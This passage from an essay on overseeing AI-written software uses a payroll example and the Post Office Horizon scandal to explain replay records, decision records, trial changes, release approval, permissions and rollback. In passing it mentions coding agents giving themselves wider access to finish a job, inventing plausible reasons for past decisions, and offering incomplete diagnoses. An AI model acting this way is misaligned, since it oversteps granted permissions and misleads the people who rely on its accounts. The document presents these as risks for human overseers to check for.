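- the settings, such as the time zone and the day the week begins;
- the version of the pay rules in force;
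- the actions taken, such as payments prepared and messages sent, and any step where a person overruled the program.

Some inputs are easy to forget, such as the current date or a figure the program fetches from a website. If the program calls an AI model while it runs, the same prompt may produce a different answer next time, so the records must include the original answer. Both the program and the coding agent should be able to add to these records but not alter or delete them. The replay should run on a copy that has no connection to the bank.

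The officer first replays the payslip without changing anything. If the copy also produces $1,480, the records probably contain everything that affected the result. If it produces $1,500, something that affected the result is missing from the records, and she should look for that first.

The copy produces $1,480, so she asks a coding agent for the cause. It replies that the program counts each shift toward the week in which the shift starts. The officer has that mistake on her list, and it would produce exactly $1,480. But an agent in a new session has no memory of writing the program, so it has inferred a cause from the code and may have stopped at the first one that fitted.

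She can test the explanation by working out what else it implies. She changes one input, raising the last 36-hour entry to 38, and compares three amounts.

| | Pay with 36 hours | Pay with 38 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pay | $1,500 | $1,560 |
| Pay if the agent's explanation is right | $1,480 | $1,520 |
| Pay in the replay | $1,480 | $1,540 |

The agent's explanation is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete. The officer goes back to the original record and changes one item at a time. The previous version of the software still gives $1,480, and so do the previous pay rules. When she changes the time zone from Los Angeles to Chicago, where the warehouse is, she gets $1,500. Los Angeles is two hours behind, so the program had started the new week at 2 a.m. Chicago time and put four hours of the shift in each week. The weeks came to 34 and 40 hours, so neither included overtime. The same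 error explains the $1,540, because 38 hours in the last part would have brought the second week to 42 hours.

The record of settings shows that the time zone changed three months ago, when the program moved to a new server. The officer can now replay every payslip since then with both time zones and list the differences. The list will include people who never complained, some of whom the program may have overpaid.

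Changing one item at a time fails when there are two causes. If the program had the wrong time zone and also counted whole shifts in the week they started, correcting either mistake alone would still give $1,480. The officer would have to try pairs of changes, and ten recorded items make 45 pairs. An agent can try them quickly, and she can check its answer by rerunning the one replay that gives the right amount.

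An organisation can easily test whether its records are good enough by picking an old payslip at random once a quarter and asking a colleague who has never replayed one to reproduce it by the end of the morning. If the colleague can't, the organisation probably couldn't answer a real complaint either.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The warehouse employee got an answer because the payroll officer wanted to find one. The British Post Office was less willing to look for one when its Horizon accounting system showed money missing from the accounts of subpostmasters, the people who run local branches. According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, based on evidence from Horizon, which turned out to be faulty. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that an Act of Parliament quashed the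 convictions on 24 May 2024.

Horizon was not written by AI, and the Post Office had access to the system through its contractor, Fujitsu. The subpostmasters had no such access, so when the screen showed a shortfall, they had no way to find out whether the money or the record was wrong.

A change in the law made their position worse. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a record of a House of Lords debate that February, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected its output. Critics objected that prosecutions could fail on these technical requirements alone. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the section ceased to apply in 2000.

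It was replaced by a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, an article by a member of the House of Lords, explains that this exception was of little use because anyone without access to the system is unlikely to have such evidence. The defendants had to say what was wrong with Horizon, while the Post Office had no similar duty to reveal what might be unreliable about it. When subpostmasters later took the Post Office to court, it spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

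The presumption still seems to stand. In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change it, and a justice minister warned in a Ministry of Justice press release against accepting digital evidence with "no questions asked". In February 2026 peers proposed restoring section 69. By the March debate, also in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), they expected the government to leave the presumption in place and change the rules of criminal procedure instead.

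On 1 May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rule changes on evidence from computer systems, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers concerned. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Most of the committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), came into force on 5 October, and the explanatory note lists no change on computer evidence.

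The committee's worry is reasonable, since so much ordinary evidence now comes from computers. But in the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, and there is no good answer yet.

The same debate covered an older case in which the records were missing too. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, a program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office said it held no information about Capture, so campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. In March 2026, the first of fewer than 30 Capture cases was on its way to the Court of Appeal, but the person convicted had already died.

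An organisation that owns AI-written software nobody can read may be unable to say what is wrong with it, but can still decide how to treat people accused because of its records. Suppose the warehouse's stock program reports that twelve laptops disappeared during one loader's shifts. Before anyone questions him, the warehouse can require its staff to establish what section 69 once required: that nobody misused the program, that it was working properly on those days, and that any known faults could not have affected the count. Somebody should also count the laptops. If the loader disputes the result, he should get the records and a replay run by someone who doesn't report to the manager accusing him.

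Systems that store evidence can also fail. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to the cover-up of a fault in the courts' software that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost. The warehouse should therefore keep some records outside the program, such as the time clock's own log, so it can notice when they differ from the program's records.

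### Diagnosis on demand

Some software developers have reached a similar conclusion after finding that they could no longer read all their code. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners and surveyed 50 graduates of a Swiss computer science department, most of them senior engineers or technical leads. One interviewee, a senior engineer at a digital agency, no longer aimed to understand every line. He wanted systems to remain diagnosable and reconstructable on demand, using logs, diagrams and other tools. Stolze and Strässle call this operational explainability.

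The requirement is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. It comes from one interviewee, who later became a co-author of the study, although Stolze had settled how to classify the interviews before the interviewee joined. Nobody tested whether teams that follow the requirement find faults faster. In the survey, 15 of the 50 respondents wanted support with monitoring and traceability tools, so many teams may not have what the requirement calls for.

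Another interviewee, a software architect, thought that how well people need to understand code depends on what is at stake. They may not need to understand the individual lines of a short-lived prototype. When a team moves a database to a new structure, or builds a feature for a system that has to recover quickly from failure, he would want someone to understand every statement precisely. A team without programmers can't do that, so it has to hire someone who can read the code or not take on such work.

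"On demand" also needs a time limit. For payroll, the limit might be one working day to explain any payslip from the last three years. The quarterly replay then shows whether the warehouse meets that limit.

### What the builders know about a program

A replay can show how the program arrived at a result, but not why somebody wanted it to work that way. People who change the program without knowing the reason may remove something important.

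In his 1985 essay "Programming as Theory Building", the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program is more than its source code because it depends on a theory in the minds of the people who built it. He used "theory" to mean working knowledge of what the program does, how it carries out its builders' intentions and how it can change. Someone with this knowledge can explain why each part is there and recognise which part a new request affects.

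Naur described a compiler that a second group took over to extend, with full documentation and advice from the original builders. In several important cases, the second group proposed additions that ignored what the existing design already offered and would have spoiled its simplicity. The original builders saw this at once. Naur concluded that nobody can recover the theory of a program from its documentation alone.

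Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, applied his argument to coding agents in 2026. She uses the term cognitive debt for the understanding a team loses when it builds faster than its members can follow. Programmers have long used technical debt to mean shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is a gap in people's understanding, so a team can accumulate it even if the agent's code is tidy.

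Storey saw this happen to a team of students in an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, the team couldn't make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together.

Experienced programmers describe the same thing. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “cognitive-debt”*, writes that he had agents add whole features and didn't review the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects and found each new feature harder to reason about. An engineering manager in Stolze and Strässle's study could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace why they were there. On one of his projects, AI-generated changes had accumulated for months before the team noticed the problems, and it had to discard and rebuild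 a substantial feature.

Storey advises teams to consider requiring that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes into use. She also suggests that they record what they changed and why, and meet regularly to rebuild their shared understanding. She considers it a sign of trouble when people hesitate to change anything, rely on one or two colleagues who know how things work, or feel that the system is becoming a black box.

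A team that can't read code can't follow the first piece of advice as intended, because fully understanding a change includes knowing how it works. The payroll officer can still say whose pay a change affects, by how much, why the warehouse wants it and what must stay the same. This narrower understanding is worth requiring for every release, but she would not have learned from it that the program depends on the server's time zone.

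### Whether a new agent can rebuild the understanding

One reply to Naur is that a coding agent can search a large program much faster than his human newcomers could, run the tests, read every recorded decision, and repeat all of this the next day. If the agent can rebuild enough understanding for the task at hand, the team may not need to know the theory itself. The agent on the healthcare platform described earlier worked this way, relying on stored records in every new session.

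Some evidence supports the reply. Stolze and Strässle cite an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers. Some developers wrote code with AI help and some without, and other developers then extended it. The experiment found no significant difference in how easy the two kinds of code were to maintain. Cuadron and Gupta's agents also built well on their own earlier code, as long as it worked.

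The same agents, however, often failed to notice when their earlier code was broken. A study by Liu and colleagues, also cited by Stolze and Strässle, examined 302,600 AI-attributed changes in 6,299 projects on GitHub and found that quality problems introduced by AI persisted and accumulated. Neither result shows that a lack of understanding caused the problems. Borg's developers could read the code they took over, so their success is weak evidence of how a payroll officer would manage with a new agent.

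A detailed specification may not fill the gap. Osmani (2026) writes in *Comprehension Debt* that two engineers working from the same specification will build programs that differ in many observable ways.

Suppose the payroll program waits two days before it uses a new bank account number. An agent told to speed up payments finds the delay, sees no test that depends on it and removes it. But the warehouse had added the delay after a fraudster posed as an employee, sent in a new account number and collected the employee's wages. Nobody wrote that reason down, in the code or elsewhere, so even a better agent couldn't have read it, and Naur's argument applies fully.

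A short decision record would have prevented this mistake:

- **Decision:** wait two days before paying into a new account, and send the employee a message at once.
- **Reason:** a false request in March 2026 diverted one employee's wages.
- **Rejected alternative:** a phone call to every employee who changes accounts, which took too much time.
- **Decided by:** the payroll officer, 2 April 2026.
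- **Reconsider if:** the bank starts checking that names and account numbers match.

The rejected alternative is easy to leave out, but without it the next agent may propose the phone calls again. The record should also note when nobody knows the reason for something. An agent asked to fill in missing reasons will usually invent plausible ones, and a year later no one could tell them from the real ones.

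Nobody seems to have compared teams that rely on human understanding with teams that rely on a new agent and good records, but an organisation can test whether the second method works for its own program.

### A trial change

A trial change is a small change that the organisation orders to see whether it can still alter the software safely. It should affect a rule that matters, rather than something like the colour of the payslip, and the domain expert must be able to work out the correct results.

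The warehouse could lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 38 in a copy of the program. An employee on $20 an hour who works 42 hours should then get 38 × 20 + 4 × 30 = $880 instead of $860. In general, for a week in which she works h hours, with h above 38, her pay should rise by

10 × min(h − 38, 2) dollars.

The smaller of the two numbers counts, because only the 39th and 40th hours get a new rate. Before the agent starts, the payroll officer checks the last pay period's timesheets and finds that 23 of the 60 employees worked more than 38 hours in at least one week. Their payslips should change by the amounts in the formula, adjusted for their hourly rates, and the other 37 should stay the same to the cent. The 40-hour cap on a trainee's working week must not change either.

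Someone who did not help build the program should make the change, using a new agent that is given only what the organisation has stored: the code, the specification, the tests the agent may see and the decision records. The person who normally works with the agent does not help, but she writes down every question that she could have answered and the records don't cover. Her list may be the most useful result of the exercise, because it shows what the organisation would lose if she left.

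The coordinator records how long it takes before the agent can run the program, the change passes every check, and the old version is restored. She also counts the failed attempts and the payslips that changed when they shouldn't have. The checks cover all existing scenarios, the held-out ones and each account's permissions, since an agent may give itself wider access to get a job done. Afterwards, the same person tells the agent to raise the threshold back to 40. All 60 payslips should then match the originals.

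The organisation should set a time limit for the whole exercise beforehand. If the law can change with a month's notice, a trial that takes three weeks is too slow, because a real change to the software also needs time for decisions and review.

The next step is to repeat the exercise with an agent from a different AI provider. A provider can withdraw a model, raise its prices or close an account, and a team without programmers has no other way to change its software. The second agent starts from the same untouched copy and must not see the first agent's solution. The results might look like this:

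| | Usual provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Until the agent could run the program | 10 minutes | 3 hours |
| From then until all checks passed | 80 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Failed attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Questions the records couldn't answer | 2 | 5 |
| Restoring the old version | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

In this exercise, the second agent worked almost as fast as the first but took three hours to get started. The likely causes are that the instructions for running the program exist only in the first provider's account, or that the passwords belong to a service that provider hosts. The organisation can move both to storage it controls. One exercise can't show which provider has the better agent, because either might do better on the next change.

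If the program sends questions to an AI model while it runs, the organisation also depends on that model's provider. Replacing the model may change the program's results even if the code stays the same, so the team has to rerun all its scenarios before it relies on the replacement.

A few successful trials are weak evidence. If four in a row succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 0.05<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 47%, at the 95% confidence level. Early successes can also mislead. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the quality of the starting program hid how little its owners understood. The organisation should therefore run a trial every few months, choose a different part of the program each time and compare the results. If a change of similar size took 90 minutes in January and a whole day in October, the program is becoming harder to change, and it may be time to pay someone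 to simplify it or rebuild it from the specification.

### Authority to hold back a release

The organisation needs to be able to do without a faulty version while somebody looks for the fault or waits for a repair. The healthcare operator could keep a faulty version out of use at one point, because no change went into use without her approval. The release system has to enforce this approval step for it to be effective. The agent's account should not be able to release anything, and the payroll officer can test this by asking the agent to release a harmless change that she hasn't approved. If the change appears in the live program, the agent can release changes without her approval.

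She also needs the right to stop a version that is already running, and an odd-looking total should be reason enough to do so. Her deputy needs the same right, because a fault may appear while she is on holiday. The person who wants the release on time should not be able to single-handedly overrule either of them.

In Stolze and Strässle's survey, 8 of the 50 respondents said that responsibility for AI-assisted code had become more diffuse. An organisation can counter this by recording who is responsible for each program and who their deputy is, and occasionally asking both people what they would do if the program went wrong that afternoon.

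### Permissions that limit the damage

A person may take hours to notice a fault, and until then only the program's permissions limit the damage. The payroll program in the earlier example can prepare payments but not send them, and a separate payment system rejects unknown accounts and unusual totals. The coding agent needs different limits. It can work on a copy of the program with invented data, so it does not need the passwords for the live database, the backups or the payment system.

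Permissions tend to grow as people grant temporary access to solve urgent problems and forget to withdraw it, so temporary access should expire automatically. Every few months, a technician can print a list of what each account can read, change, send and delete, and the payroll officer can ask why the program needs each permission. She can object to a payroll program being able to delete backups without understanding its code.

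The means of stopping the program must not depend on the program. A stop button on the program's own screen may fail when the program does. The officer should also be able to have the program's access to the payment system withdrawn, which works even if the button fails. If the program is stopped after 35 of 60 wages have gone out, somebody has to know which 35, or the next attempt will pay those people twice. The bank's list of payments is the right source, because the same fault may have made the program's own list wrong.

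### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means replacing the current version of a program with an earlier one that worked. The organisation needs to store a copy of each released version, with its settings, where the agent can't delete it. It also needs someone who can restore a copy without the agent's help, since the agent or its provider may be the reason for the rollback.

Restoring the old program is usually easier than dealing with the data that the new version has written in the meantime. Suppose the old version of the payroll program stores working time in hours and the new one stores it in minutes. After a week, the warehouse goes back to the old version, which reads a 40-hour week, stored as 2,400 minutes, as 2,400 hours. At $20 an hour and $30 for overtime, it calculates one employee's pay as $800 + 2,360 × $30 = $71,600. The limit on total payments would probably catch this,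 but smaller misreadings could get through.

Restoring last week's data along with last week's program avoids the mismatch, but it loses everything that people have entered since then. The warehouse needs a separate record of those entries, such as the time clock's log, so that it can enter them again. Before any release that changes how the program stores its data, the team should test going back to the old version on a copy. It installs the new version, enters a few days of invented work, returns to the old version and compares the payslips. If going back is impossible, the officer should know before she approves the release.

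A rollback can't undo payments or emails, so the organisation also needs a plan for correcting each kind of action the program can take. The plan needs to include the name of the person to call at the bank or the regulator.

### A fallback that staff have practised

If no earlier version is worth going back to, or all of them have the fault, people have to do the work without the program. At ten minutes a payslip, two clerks can finish 60 payslips in five hours. A company with 2,000 employees would need 333 hours of work. It might arrange for an outside payroll firm to take over or, after checking with a lawyer that this is allowed, pay everyone the same as last time and correct the amounts later.

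The clerks also need a copy of the hours, hourly rates and account numbers outside the program before they can start. The warehouse can export these every week to a file that opens in an ordinary spreadsheet, and protect that file as carefully as the original.

Above all, the clerks need practice. Once or twice a year, the officer can declare the program unavailable for a morning and have them work out ten payslips from the exported file, including one with a night shift and one with paid leave. She times them and compares their results with the program's. Every difference comes from either a gap in the clerks' knowledge or a fault in the program, so the exercise also independently checks the program. New staff should take part, because otherwise, in a few years, there may be nobody left who has calculated pay by hand.

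The fallback largely determines whether the officer can use her authority to stop the program. She can stop it on a suspicion if the only consequence is that two clerks work late. But if 60 people would go without wages on Friday, she will hesitate, and her manager will press her to let it run. She should also decide when the program starts again. A reasonable condition is that the payslip that revealed the fault now replays correctly, all the scenarios pass, and someone has found and corrected the other affected payslips.
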